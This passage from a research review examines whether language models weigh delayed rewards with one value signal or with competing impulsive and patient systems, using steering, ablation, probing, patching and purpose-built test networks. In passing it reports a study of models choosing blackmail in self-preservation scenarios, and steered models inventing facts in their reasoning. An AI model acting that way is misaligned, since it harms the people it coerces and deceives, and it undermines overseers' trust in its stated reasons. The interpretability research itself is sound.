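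A change in δ alone doesn't fit either. If the ratio grows steadily with delay, the median lies between the ratios at 30 and 90 days. A change in δ that produced a ratio of 56 at ten years would produce only 1.03 at 30 days and 1.10 at 90. A larger change could bring the ratio to 4.9 by 90 days, but it would push the multiplier under negative steering past the limit of 100 within a year, and the researchers mark only the ten-year value as having reached that limit.

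Changing both parameters fits the published summary figures well. If β differs by a factor of 4.7 between the two steering conditions and δ differs slightly, the median ratio is 4.9, the ten-year ratio is 56 and the average ratio is 7.3. This average is close to the ratio of the average multipliers, 8.34 and 1.12, which is 7.4. But this explanation implies that under negative steering the model would choose $100 now over $400 in an hour.

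A single hyperbola fits fairly well without that implication. If steering moves k between 0.0002 and 0.054 per day, the median ratio is about 4.2, and the multiplier under negative steering passes 100 at ten years. The average ratio is about 7, somewhat below the measured 8.34. The two explanations differ most at the shortest delays, where the hyperbola predicts almost no effect. The report that most of the shift occurs at long delays therefore favours the hyperbola, but only weakly, because the prompts offered 10 and 100 times the immediate amount with nothing in between. A model that switches at 11 times the immediate amount gets the same score as one that switches at 99 times.

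An apparent change in β could also come from a bias toward one answer. If steering just makes the model more likely to say "now", the later amount has to overcome an extra penalty that is the same proportion of the immediate amount at every delay, as with a lower β. The money prompt always mentions the immediate amount first, so a stronger preference for the first option would have the same result. Since the effect of steering grows with delay, such a bias can't explain the whole effect.

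Choices between two delayed rewards would help separate the effects of β and δ. When the options are $100 in 30 days and a larger amount in 60 days, β cancels out, so any remaining effect of steering must come from δ or from something outside the β-δ model. These prompts also avoid the word "now".

Changing β without changing δ wouldn't show whether a model has one value signal or two competing systems. In the two-system version of the beta-delta model, the impulsive system's weight is 1 − β, so a vector that changed only β could be shifting the balance between two systems. It could equally be changing one penalty in a single value calculation. The table shows the same problem for hyperbolic discounting, where raising one system's discount rate and shifting the balance between two systems have similar effects. Researchers need to find out whether each valuation can guide choices without the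 other.

### A double dissociation for delayed rewards

Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation when they suspect two functions are separate, in which damage to one area impairs the first function but not the second, and damage to another area does the reverse.

The chooser that is 40% impulsive (k = 0.2) and 60% patient (k = 0.002) values $100 in 30 days 1.25 times as much as $50 now, so it waits. Removing the impulsive valuation raises this ratio to 1.89, and removing the patient valuation instead lowers it to 0.29.

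The intact chooser already prefers $100 in 30 days to $50 now, so this choice can reverse only when the patient valuation is removed. A full test also needs a choice that reverses when the impulsive valuation is removed, such as $50 now or $65 in 30 days. The table gives the value of the second option divided by the value of the first, so a number above 1 means the chooser prefers the second option. The last two columns show the effect of disabling the codes for delay or amount in a network with a single value signal and k = 0.02.

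| Choice | Intact mixture | Impulsive valuation removed | Patient valuation removed | Single value, delay code removed | Single value, amount code removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 now or $65 in 30 days | 0.81 | 1.23 | 0.19 | 1.30 | 0.63 |
| $50 now or $100 in 30 days | 1.25 | 1.89 | 0.29 | 2.00 | 0.63 |
| $50 or $100, both in 30 days | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| $100 in 30 days or $100 in 180 days | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

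Choices that involve money now can't distinguish a single value signal from competing systems. A single-value network that loses its delay code always chooses the larger reward, however late it comes, so it looks patient. If it loses its amount code instead, it always chooses the sooner reward and looks impulsive. A researcher who used only these choices would find an apparent double dissociation in a network with one value signal.

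The other two choices reveal the difference. Without an amount code, the network values $50 and $100 equally when both arrive in 30 days. Without a delay code, it values $100 in 30 days the same as $100 in 180 days. A network that still has either the impulsive or the patient valuation chooses the larger reward in the first case and the sooner one in the second. Researchers should therefore require the network to pass both kinds of test after each ablation, and fit a discount curve to the remaining choices.

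Halving the value signal makes choices more random without moving the indifference point. Removing it entirely leaves the model with no basis for preferring either reward, so the order or labels of the options determine its choice. The model then fails to choose $100 over $50 even when both arrive in 30 days. Removing both valuations from a competing-systems network should have the same result. If choices still depend on amount and delay after both are removed, the researcher has missed a component that values the options.

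If the model's log-probability differences are proportional to value, the differences left by the two ablations should add up to the intact model's difference. In the intact mixture, waiting for $100 is worth $12.32 more than taking $50 now. The weighted patient valuation alone favors waiting by $26.60, and the weighted impulsive valuation alone favors taking the $50 by $14.29, which together give the same $12.32, apart from rounding. If the model's differences don't add up this way, the systems interact, or each ablation has changed something else.

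Such a test could target the heads that scored highest for short-term and long-term answers in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' gradient analysis. However, the two groups overlapped more as the researchers included more components, and the model barely responded to the size of the reward.

### Backup components and general damage

Backup components can make a large system look small. Suppose a researcher removes the impulsive valuation and another part of the network replaces 70% of it, the share Heimersheim and Nanda cite for one measured case. The indifference point for a reward in 30 days then falls from $80 to only $73, instead of the $53 that complete removal would produce. If the patient valuation has no backup, removing it still raises the indifference point to $350. The researcher would see one weak effect and one strong one, and might conclude that only the patient system exists.

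To check whether other components take over the valuation after an ablation, researchers can compare those components' outputs before and after it. If some do take over, they can hold those components at their original outputs and repeat the test.

Replacing a component's output with its average disrupts the model less than setting it to zero, but the average may still favour one option. If the impulsive component favours the immediate reward in most prompts, its average does too, and the ablated model keeps a constant bias that looks like a lower β. When the component acts on the answer letters, presenting every choice in both orders reduces the problem, because its effects towards A and B then cancel in the average.

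Strong steering can also cause general damage. At a strength of 128, the vector that Mráz and Shenk added was 36% to 63% as long as the residual stream. They tested the same direction on 180 travel-planning tasks and counted how many common-sense requirements each plan met. Moderate long-term steering improved the results, but short-term steering and the strongest long-term steering made them worse. The drop under the strongest long-term steering suggests general damage at the strength that gave the main figures for money. The drop under short-term steering is harder to interpret, because a shorter horizon alone might make a model plan badly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that output became incoherent at a strength of 60 in their smaller model.

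Researchers can reduce this risk by increasing the steering strength in small steps and asking control questions at each step. Some of the money prompts can serve as controls because they offer the same amount now or later. If a model chooses to wait for no extra money, steering has impaired its decision-making rather than increased its patience.

### Heuristic and deliberative features in altruistic choice

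No delayed-reward experiment described here has tested for a double dissociation, but researchers have tried to separate the mechanisms behind other kinds of choice. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used labels from the theory of two kinds of thinking. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct play the dictator game, in which a player divides $100 with an anonymous stranger. The model gave away an average of 49.1% when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when it was called selfish.

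The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the 2,048 features that differed most consistently between the two prompts. They then measured how often each feature was active on two sets of unrelated tasks, one covering sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions, and the other covering arithmetic and multi-step reasoning. They labelled 327 features "System 1" because these were relatively more active on the first set, and 328 "System 2" because these were relatively more active on the second.

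Under the generous prompt, replacing the activations of the System 2 features with their values from the selfish prompt reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to the System 1 features reduced it by 1.0 point, hardly more than the 0.6 points for an equally large random sample of the unlabelled features. Replacing activations under the selfish prompt with values from the generous prompt gave a similar pattern.

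This is a difference in importance, not a double dissociation. Zhang and colleagues did not find a choice for which the System 1 features mattered more, and changing either group moved giving in the same direction. They also formed the groups by ranking the features and taking the top and bottom thirds, which would produce two groups even if the features formed a continuous range.

A simpler explanation for the stronger effect is that the System 2 features were generally closer to the output. They were more common in layers 21 to 26, while System 1 features were more common in layers 13 to 20. Some System 2 features promote words such as "split" and "50", or "zero" and "0", which are almost the answers themselves, so changing these features may alter the answer after the model has compared the options. Zhang and colleagues say that their labels describe when features are active and do not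 imply that the model has human-like dual processes.

They also applied their steering vector to a choice between money today and 10% more in a year. That task has only one delay, so it can't separate a change in β from a change in δ.

### Intrinsic and prompted values

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing for two mechanisms. "Value" here means a general priority such as security, achievement or benevolence, not the worth of a reward. Han, Lim and colleagues tested whether a model expresses such a priority in the same way by default as when a prompt tells it to. For each of ten priorities, they collected responses with and without an instruction to favour it. In each condition, they took the average activation for responses that expressed the priority and subtracted the average for those that did not. This gave each priority an "intrinsic"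 vector from the uninstructed responses and a "prompted" vector from the instructed ones.

The two vectors partly overlapped. To find out what each could do alone, the researchers removed from each vector the part that lay along the other:

v_intrinsic only = v_int − [(v_int·v_pr)/(v_pr·v_pr)]v_pr

They then steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the full vectors and with what remained. The table shows how much more strongly the model expressed the target priority, on average across five languages.

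| Steering vector | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free-form answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted vector kept 73% of its effect and the intrinsic vector kept 27%. In free-form answers, both kept about half. The prompted part therefore looks much more independent on the questionnaire than in free-form answers, and a researcher who used only the questionnaire would have overestimated the difference between the two vectors.

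Han and colleagues also found that steering with the intrinsic part produced more varied wording. The difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors pointed in a similar direction for all ten priorities, and steering along the average difference also made the model follow instructions better in a translation task unrelated to values. This is better evidence for separate functions than labels alone, because the parts have different effects outside the original test. But the prompted part seems to be a general tendency to follow instructions, added to a shared representation of the priority, rather than a second way of valuing things.

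The same mistake is possible with delayed rewards. A researcher might build one vector from a model's ordinary choices and another from its choices when told to be patient, and find that they differ. But the second vector could contain the instruction-following component, which would appear for any instruction. Comparing a prompt that asks for patience with one that asks for impatience would remove most of that component, because the model follows an instruction in both cases.

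Removing the overlap between two vectors leaves a remainder unless they are exactly parallel, even if they differ only because of noise in the averages. A remainder alone therefore does not establish independence. To count as a separate valuation, it would have to respond to both amount and delay and produce its own discount curve.

### Choosing and rating risks

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built their steering vector from a model's choices. They had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct make 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. They used these choices to estimate how strongly the model preferred each gamble, then fitted a regression that predicted this preference from the model's activations. They used the regression weights as the steering vector.

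The vector moved the model towards or away from risk in four standard gambles, while a vector built from words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect. This difference is a reason to try the same approach with delayed rewards, because both Qwen3 vectors came from the wording of answers, not from choices about money. However, a regression on subjective value could combine separate codes for amount and delay, as a probe can, so the resulting vector would need the same controls.

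The best layer for steering depended on the task. It was layer 39 for choices between gambles and layer 8 for rating the riskiness of 150 everyday activities, such as bungee jumping. Zhu and colleagues compare this difference to perception coming before decision in people. The result shows that the two tasks are sensitive to the vector at different depths, but not that the model has two valuations of risk. The tasks require different kinds of answers, and the researchers did not disable anything to test whether the model could lose one ability and keep the other.

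They also measured risk preference a second way, by asking the model for the most it would pay to play each gamble, and fitted another vector to those answers. The two vectors had a correlation of −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10 and 0.64 at layer 41. Two measurements of what should be one preference therefore gave almost unrelated directions in some layers. If researchers find different directions for impulsive and patient choices, they should check that these differ from each other more than two directions fitted to the same choices by different methods do.

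## Written reasoning as a possible deliberative system

The experiments so far examined models that answer with a letter or a word, so any second system had to operate within a single pass through the layers. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each new token takes another pass through the same layers and can draw on the text written so far. Deliberation could therefore happen across the sequence of tokens, with the same layers producing both the quick answer and the considered one.

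If written reasoning is the patient system, researchers can easily test half of a double dissociation by switching the reasoning off. The other half requires disabling the impulsive system while leaving the reasoning intact, which is hard because the layers that would carry an impulsive valuation also write the reasoning. Researchers can also use the length of the reasoning as something like a response time, which one-word answers lack.

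A change in reasoning style is weak evidence that a model has two systems. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) extracted a direction that shifts a model between short, direct reasoning and longer reasoning with repeated checks, and compared the two styles to System 1 and System 2 thinking. The direction's effect could come from two systems or from one adjustable process, as is also true of steering for patience.

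Researchers also have to measure preference differently. Once the text has concluded that waiting is better, the answer is usually almost certain, so its log-probability mostly shows that the answer agrees with the text. The model's preference is an average over all the texts z that it might write:

p(later) = Σ p(z) × p(later | z)

If 60 of 100 sampled texts lead the model to wait, its log-probability difference between waiting and not waiting is log(0.60/0.40), or 0.41, even if each run looks certain. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues for this reason that studying one sampled text per prompt is inadequate.

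### Patience with and without reasoning

Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated their binary search for indifference points, this time letting the two Qwen3 models write up to 200 tokens of reasoning before each answer. They also had the models play a person in treatment for heroin addiction, because people in such treatment discount later rewards about twice as steeply as others. The table shows how many of the 27 questions had an indifference point.

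| Model and role | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, stable job | 26 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin treatment | 24 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B, stable job | 8 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin treatment | 9 | 13 |

Reasoning made Qwen3-4B less willing to wait. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, writing that the $31 provided "immediate access to the money". Its mean discount rate, k, fell from 0.076 to 0.043, which would usually indicate more patience, but the mean excludes the 17 questions on which it never switched.

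In the role of the heroin patient, Qwen3-8B, by contrast, chose the later reward on 22 of the 27 original questions and described waiting as part of recovery. But it also chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today, as practice in "impulse control". Its text sounds like self-control, but a process that weighed the rewards would have chosen the $54 today, since waiting brought no extra money.

Some answers contradicted the reasoning before them. In the same role, Qwen3-4B wrote "I would prefer $14 today" and then chose $280 in 19 days. Offered $47 today or $924 in 160 days, it argued for the $47 and took it. When the later amount rose to $925, it gave almost the same argument but chose to wait. The search records this switch as an indifference point with a k of 0.117, which is also the median that Rios-Sialer and colleagues report for the three points in that condition. At least one of those three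 points therefore depends on an answer that contradicted the model's written reasoning.

These models reasoned briefly because a prompt asked them to. Qwen3-4B also has a trained thinking mode, which hardly changed its choices in the deadline test. When there was no deadline, it chose the ten-year reward 97% of the time with thinking on and 99% with it off, a difference of about two answers out of 96. The rate with thinking off was already too close to 100% for the test to show whether thinking increases patience.

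Reasoning can make choices more orderly in one task and not in another. Tak and colleagues found that thinking modes made models follow basic rules of rational choice more closely, such as avoiding circular preferences. When Qwen3-4B reasoned about gambles, it switched almost exactly where the expected value passed the sure amount. Yet in delay choices it still needed a smaller premium for a longer wait. This may be because a model can calculate an expected value from the numbers in the prompt, but a delay choice doesn't supply a discount rate.

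The gambles also show that written reasoning can be compatible with a single value signal. A model that writes "100/1.6 = 62.50, which is more than 50" is computing and comparing values in text, as the single-value account describes.

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested 12 models on lists of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They told each model to be future-oriented or present-oriented and asked where in the list it would first choose to wait. The implied discount factors could differ by at most 0.33 between the two instructions. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came near that maximum. Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented.

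The two reasoning models chose later rewards more often when told to think of the future, but they also moved towards sooner rewards when told to think of the present, so the result shows responsiveness to instructions rather than greater patience. It may also reflect how well each model handled the format, since grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial and a small Llama model's answers were scattered. Because the comparison is between different models, their training could explain the result as well as their reasoning.

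### Nudges under two reasoning settings

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, varied the reasoning setting within each model. In their experiment, 3,600 agents built on six models shopped in a simulated online grocery store. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, for a total of 21,600 choices. Some agents found one product already selected, which the researchers class as a nudge that works automatically. Others saw one product marked as having the highest customer satisfaction, which they class as a nudge that works through reflection. Half the agents in each condition used no reasoning and half used high reasoning.

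Without a nudge, agents chose the target product about half the time. High reasoning reduced acceptance of the preselected product from 92% to 86% and raised acceptance of the product with the satisfaction label from 96% to 98%. The effects varied widely between models. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning cut acceptance of the preselected product from 84% to 48%, so the nudge no longer had any effect. In GPT-5.4-mini, it raised acceptance of the labelled product from 91% to 99%.

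Reasoning therefore did not simply restrain a first impulse. Dual-process theory predicts these opposite effects if reasoning gives more weight to a reflective system. But a single valuation that took in more of the page would also produce them, because customer satisfaction, unlike preselection, is a reason to buy a product. Keeping a preselected product also takes no click, so some agents may have skipped the choice without valuing that product more. Halimeh and colleagues limit the analogy to observable behaviour.

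The settings also may not turn reasoning off completely. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that Gemini 3 Flash, a related model, still reasons a little at its lowest setting, and that settings are not comparable across providers.

### Override, revision and justification

Suppose a model chooses $50 now over $100 in 30 days when it answers immediately, but chooses the $100 when it reasons in writing first. By analogy with self-control in people, the reasoning might override an impulsive valuation that still favors the $50. Or it might change the value the model assigns to the $100, replacing the original valuation. If a model chooses the $100 either way, the reasoning may only justify a choice already made.

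Researchers can tell whether a transformer's written reasoning overrides a quick valuation or revises it by testing whether the answer still uses that valuation. Later reasoning cannot change the activations at the prompt's tokens, so any quick valuation the model stored there is still available when it answers.

The table gives predictions for three models that all have the same indifference point after reasoning. In the override model, the quick valuation (k = 0.2) has a weight of 40%, and reasoning adds a patient valuation (k = 0.002) with a weight of 60%. In the revision model, reasoning replaces the same quick valuation with one where k = 0.02. In the justification model, k is 0.02 from the start, and the reasoning text doesn't affect the answer.

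| Measurement | Override | Revision | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference point without reasoning | $350 | $350 | $80 |
| Indifference point with reasoning | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Fall in the value of $100 if the delay goes from 30 to 180 days only in what the answer reads from the prompt | $4.63 | $0 | $40.76 |
| Fall if the delay changes only in the reasoning | $12.49 | $40.76 | $0 |

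Switching reasoning off can therefore identify justification, but cannot separate override from revision.

### Reading the leaning before reasoning starts

The simplest way to measure a model's initial preference is to make it answer without reasoning first. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret "some" and "or", did this by adding an empty thinking block to the prompt while keeping the weights and the rest of the prompt the same. It also cut the reasoning off after 64 to 2,048 tokens. Using these cut-offs on choices between sooner and later rewards would show when the indifference point moves during reasoning.

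Researchers can probe for the leaning without interrupting the model. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a software tool in response to a request. Probes applied before the first reasoning token scored above 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. Their predictions agreed with those of probes applied at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

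The request often makes clear whether a suitable tool is available, so the probe may be detecting that information and not a decision that the reasoning later justifies. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared its probes with a baseline that used only the text. In a model trained to reason about whether to intervene, the probes predicted the decision only slightly better than the baseline for most of the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end. When the model answered without reasoning, the probes scored 0.997 from the start, against a baseline of 0.621. Some models therefore seem to form a choice while they write. Choices between sooner and later rewards could also form this way, or they could be made before the reasoning begins.

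Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models along the direction for calling a tool. At the highest strength on one set of requests, steering towards a call changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning and 29% without. Reasoning should have reduced this effect if it corrected bad leanings, but the written reasoning often supported the new decision with invented facts. When asked to play a song with only a volume tool available, the steered model set the volume to 100. However, the researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so they influenced its reasoning as well as its initial leaning.

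The length of a model's reasoning is not a dependable sign of self-control. If resisting an impulse takes effort, the model should reason for longer when it resists. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B away from calling a tool on these requests, its reasoning was 2.3 times as long when it resisted and 1.4 times as long when it gave in. But when they steered it towards a call, its reasoning was no longer than before when it resisted and 1.75 times as long when it gave in.

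Probes used during the reasoning can also pick up the next option named instead of the final choice. Just before the text names an option, the activations must contain that name, whichever option the model finally chooses. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the next option named and for the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, just before the text named a wrong option, the probes identified that option 96.6% of the time and the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. In Qwen3-8B, on other questions and with a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next option named.

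When a model chooses between two rewards, researchers have to probe before mentions of both the chosen and the rejected reward. If they probed only before mentions of the rejected reward, the next option named would always be the opposite of the final answer, so a probe for one would also be a probe for the other.

### Cutting and replacing the reasoning

If a model gives the same answer when researchers remove its written reasoning, the reasoning was not necessary for that answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier tests in which models often gave the same answer after researchers cut short or corrupted their reasoning. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) used another version of this test, comparing models that reason before deciding with models that decide first and then explain, so the explanation cannot affect the decision.

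Researchers can test whether the content of a model's reasoning matters by replacing it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three models and found that the reasoning shapes the output. This shows that inserted text can change an answer, but not that a model's own text normally does. The content can also matter little. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on maths problems paired with reasoning from unrelated problems still solved 82% of problems like those in training. A delay experiment should therefore include irrelevant text of the same length, in case extra tokens alone change the choice.

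Handwritten replacements can underestimate the effect of reasoning. Macar and colleagues studied scenarios in which models consider blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other texts barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, while sentences with the same meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects. Removing statements about self-preservation made almost no difference, so a model's stated motive may not drive its choice. The same could be true of Qwen3-4B's remarks about needing immediate access to money.

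Their transplant test is the best suited to studying delay choices. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the opening sentences of this reasoning to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. Across 40 questions, the more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. A leaning can therefore influence the written reasoning in many small ways, and that reasoning can then push the answer in the same direction, so it neither overrides the leaning nor merely justifies an answer it didn't affect. To apply the test to delayed rewards, researchers could collect reasoning written after a prompt about an urgent bill, choose texts that never mention the bill, and move them to a prompt without one.

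### Patching between runs with and without reasoning

Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched a model that has no thinking mode, partly because reasoning text would have shifted the token positions. The original Qwen3-4B can run with thinking on or off. At the token just before the answer, researchers could copy the outputs of single heads and MLPs from one kind of run to the other. If the same components matter in both, the quick and considered answers share a route to the output, which both the single-signal and competing-systems accounts allow.

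To separate override from revision, researchers need to change the prompt information that reaches the answer directly while keeping the reasoning fixed. They can run the model on prompts with delays of 30 and 180 days, then use path patching so that only the answer's position receives information from the 180-day prompt. The reasoning tokens keep their activations from the 30-day run. The reverse experiment keeps the 30-day prompt and substitutes reasoning from the 180-day run. If the first change affects the answer, the model is still using the prompt directly when it answers. That effect suggests a surviving impulsive valuation only if it also depends on the amount and follows a steep discount curve.

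The reasoning in these runs should not restate the delay. If it contains "180 days" when the delay in the prompt is 30, the model may start correcting the mismatch, which would change the answer for a reason unrelated to patience.

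## Testing the method on networks whose mechanism is known

Each of these tests can give the wrong answer, and nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary language model. Researchers can estimate how often a test is wrong by running it on networks they have built with either a single value signal or two valuation systems. Suppose a test finds two systems in 90% of the networks that have two. If it also finds two in 30% of the networks that have one, a researcher who started with even odds should put the chance of two systems at 75% after a positive result. If that false alarm rate were 5%, the chance would be about 95%. If it were 90%, the chance would stay at 50%, because a positive result would be equally likely for either kind of network.

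### Building networks that choose alike

The networks must make identical choices, or a researcher could tell them apart by behaviour alone. This is possible because a fixed mixture of two valuations is equivalent to one discount function. Under a mixture that gives 40% weight to an impulsive valuation (k = 0.2) and 60% to a patient one (k = 0.002), $100 in 30 days is worth $62.32 now. Researchers can train every network to prefer this reward to $50 now by the same margin, and to match the mixture on thousands of other pairs of rewards.

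Training a network only on choices doesn't determine which mechanism it learns, so researchers have to build in the one they want. One way is to set the weights directly with Tracr, which compiles a short program into a working transformer. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in such a transformer are zero. A method that works on it may therefore fail on a trained network.

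The alternative is interchange intervention training. Researchers assign each step of the intended algorithm to particular heads or MLPs. During training, they copy those components' activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another, as in activation patching, and penalise the network if its answer differs from the one the algorithm would give after the same swap. In the table, the network chooses between $50 now and $100 in 30 days, and the copied activations come from a run in which the delay is 180 days.

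| Copied from the 180-day run | Value of the $100 | Required choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $62.32 | Wait |
| Impulsive valuation | $57.68 | Wait |
| Patient valuation | $49.83 | Take the $50 |
| Both valuations, or the single value | $45.20 | Take the $50 |

Researchers would train a two-valuation network on all four rows. A single-value network has no separate valuations to copy, so they would train it on only the first and last rows.

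Gupta and colleagues found that this procedure is flawed because it never tests the components to which researchers have assigned no role. In the networks they trained, those components often affected the output. A network labelled as having a single value signal could therefore contain part of a second valuation in its unassigned components, which would make the label wrong. Gupta and colleagues' stricter version also copies activations into the unassigned components and penalises any change in the output.

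Gupta and colleagues used it to train 86 small transformers, most of them in one to eight hours on a single graphics processor. In the sample they compared, the weights were distributed much as in an ordinary trained transformer. Replacing an unassigned component's output with its average had no effect, but setting it to zero sometimes did. They note that this may mean the built-in circuits are not entirely accurate, although researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable.

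### Running the tests blind

One team should build the networks and another should test them without knowing which mechanism each one uses. The testers should set their decision rules in advance, because someone free to try many layers and prompts can usually find some sign of two systems. The set should also include networks that fit neither account, since a language model might also fit neither.

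| Mechanism built in | How the network treats $100 in 30 days | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Single value | One signal of 62.32 | One system |
| Two valuations | Signals of 14.29 and 94.34, weighted 40% and 60% | Two systems |
| Single value with an unused valuation | A signal of 62.32 controls the choice, and a signal of 14.29 affects nothing | One system |
| Many discount rates | Many exponential values that average about 62.32 | Neither |
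| Separate attributes | Compares the amounts, compares the delays, and never values the option | Neither |

The network with an unused valuation is included to expose tests that rely on probes. A probe would detect an impulsive valuation in this network, which could easily lead someone using such a test to conclude wrongly that the network has two systems.

For each method, the testers then count false alarms (two systems reported where there is one), misses (one system reported where there are two) and undecided cases. If a method gives no false alarms in 20 single-value networks, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 5% takes about 60 single-value networks with no false alarms, and these should differ in size and random starting weights.

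Calibration also shows whether two tests tend to be wrong about the same networks. If each test wrongly reports competing systems in 20% of single-value networks and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 4% of those networks. That figure could rise to 20% if both tests rely on the same misleading direction, as when a researcher steers with a probe's weights.

Benchmarks show that such errors can be large. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network with a known circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. They scored how well each method identified the circuit's connections, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method, an approximation based on gradients, scored 0.81. Patching every connection exactly scored 0.28, worse than a random ranking at 0.44. They suggest that exact patching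 scored low because it is slow, which led them to use too few examples, and because testing each connection alone can mispredict what happens when several change together.

That result comes from one network, and patching did better on others. On 16 of Gupta and colleagues' networks, a search that removes connections by patching was among the most accurate of five methods. It was clearly more accurate than a method that learns which components to keep, although an earlier comparison, on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, could not show which of the two was better. Gradients in Gupta and colleagues' networks were unusually small, which may have disadvantaged some of the other methods. A method's error rate can therefore depend on how researchers built the test networks.

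Neither benchmark includes choices between sooner and later rewards. Their scores for known circuits also measure whether a method finds the right components, not whether those components compute one valuation or two.

### When a network implements an algorithm

For the two teams to agree on a verdict, they need a definition of what it means for a network to have two valuations. The theory of causal abstraction provides one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define when a network implements an algorithm. A researcher can apply the definition in five steps:

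1. Write the algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for calculating each one from the others. For competing systems, the variables are the amounts and delays, the two valuations of each option, and the answer.
2. Choose a map that translates the network's activations into values of these variables.
3. Run the algorithm on one prompt, but set one variable to the value it has on a second prompt.
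4. Make the corresponding swap in the network.
5. Compare the two answers, and repeat for every variable and many pairs of prompts.

If the answers always match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In symbols,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ maps the network's state to the algorithm's. Making the change i in the network and then applying τ must give the same result as making the change ω(i) in the algorithm. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the answers match.

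Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. In 17 + 25, the units add up to more than 9, so the algorithm carries a one and gives 42. In 30 + 47, it carries nothing. If the carry in the first sum is replaced with the zero from the second, the algorithm gives 32. If the network also gives 32 after the corresponding swap inside it, that is evidence that it carries the one. At its best layer, one widely used search method reached 65% agreement in Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma-2 2B. Since nobody knows how these models add, a low score could mean that they don't carry the one or that the method failed to find where they do. Testing the method on a network built to carry the one would help to tell these explanations apart.

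That method, distributed alignment search, is useful because networks rarely store a variable in a separate set of neurons. It learns a rotation of the activations, so it can look for a variable along any direction. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judged whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. Researchers could not match the expected algorithm to groups of the network's neurons, but they could match it to the rotated activations.

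Under this definition, a network with two valuations of delayed rewards also implements the single-value algorithm, because the map can group the two valuations and treat 0.4V_I + 0.6V_P as V. Swapping both valuations together then changes the answer just as swapping V would. A perfect score for the single-value algorithm therefore does not rule out competing systems. Researchers also have to test the two-valuation algorithm, and only its failure would count against competing systems.

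### More than one algorithm can fit

Even a perfect score for the detailed algorithm may not settle the question. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 parts of the network that could do the whole task alone. On average, each part had about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. They also tested two candidate algorithms for the task and found that both could be mapped onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 ways altogether.

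Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks.

These tasks have only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so few swaps are available to tell algorithms apart. Delayed-reward choices vary in amount and delay, which should exclude many more candidates. The effect of training on several tasks also suggests that calibration networks should do more than choose. For example, they could also be trained to rate single rewards and identify the option to reject. The finding also makes the networks' labels less certain, because a network built to implement one algorithm may also implement others. The builders should therefore search each single-value network for two valuations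 before handing it over.

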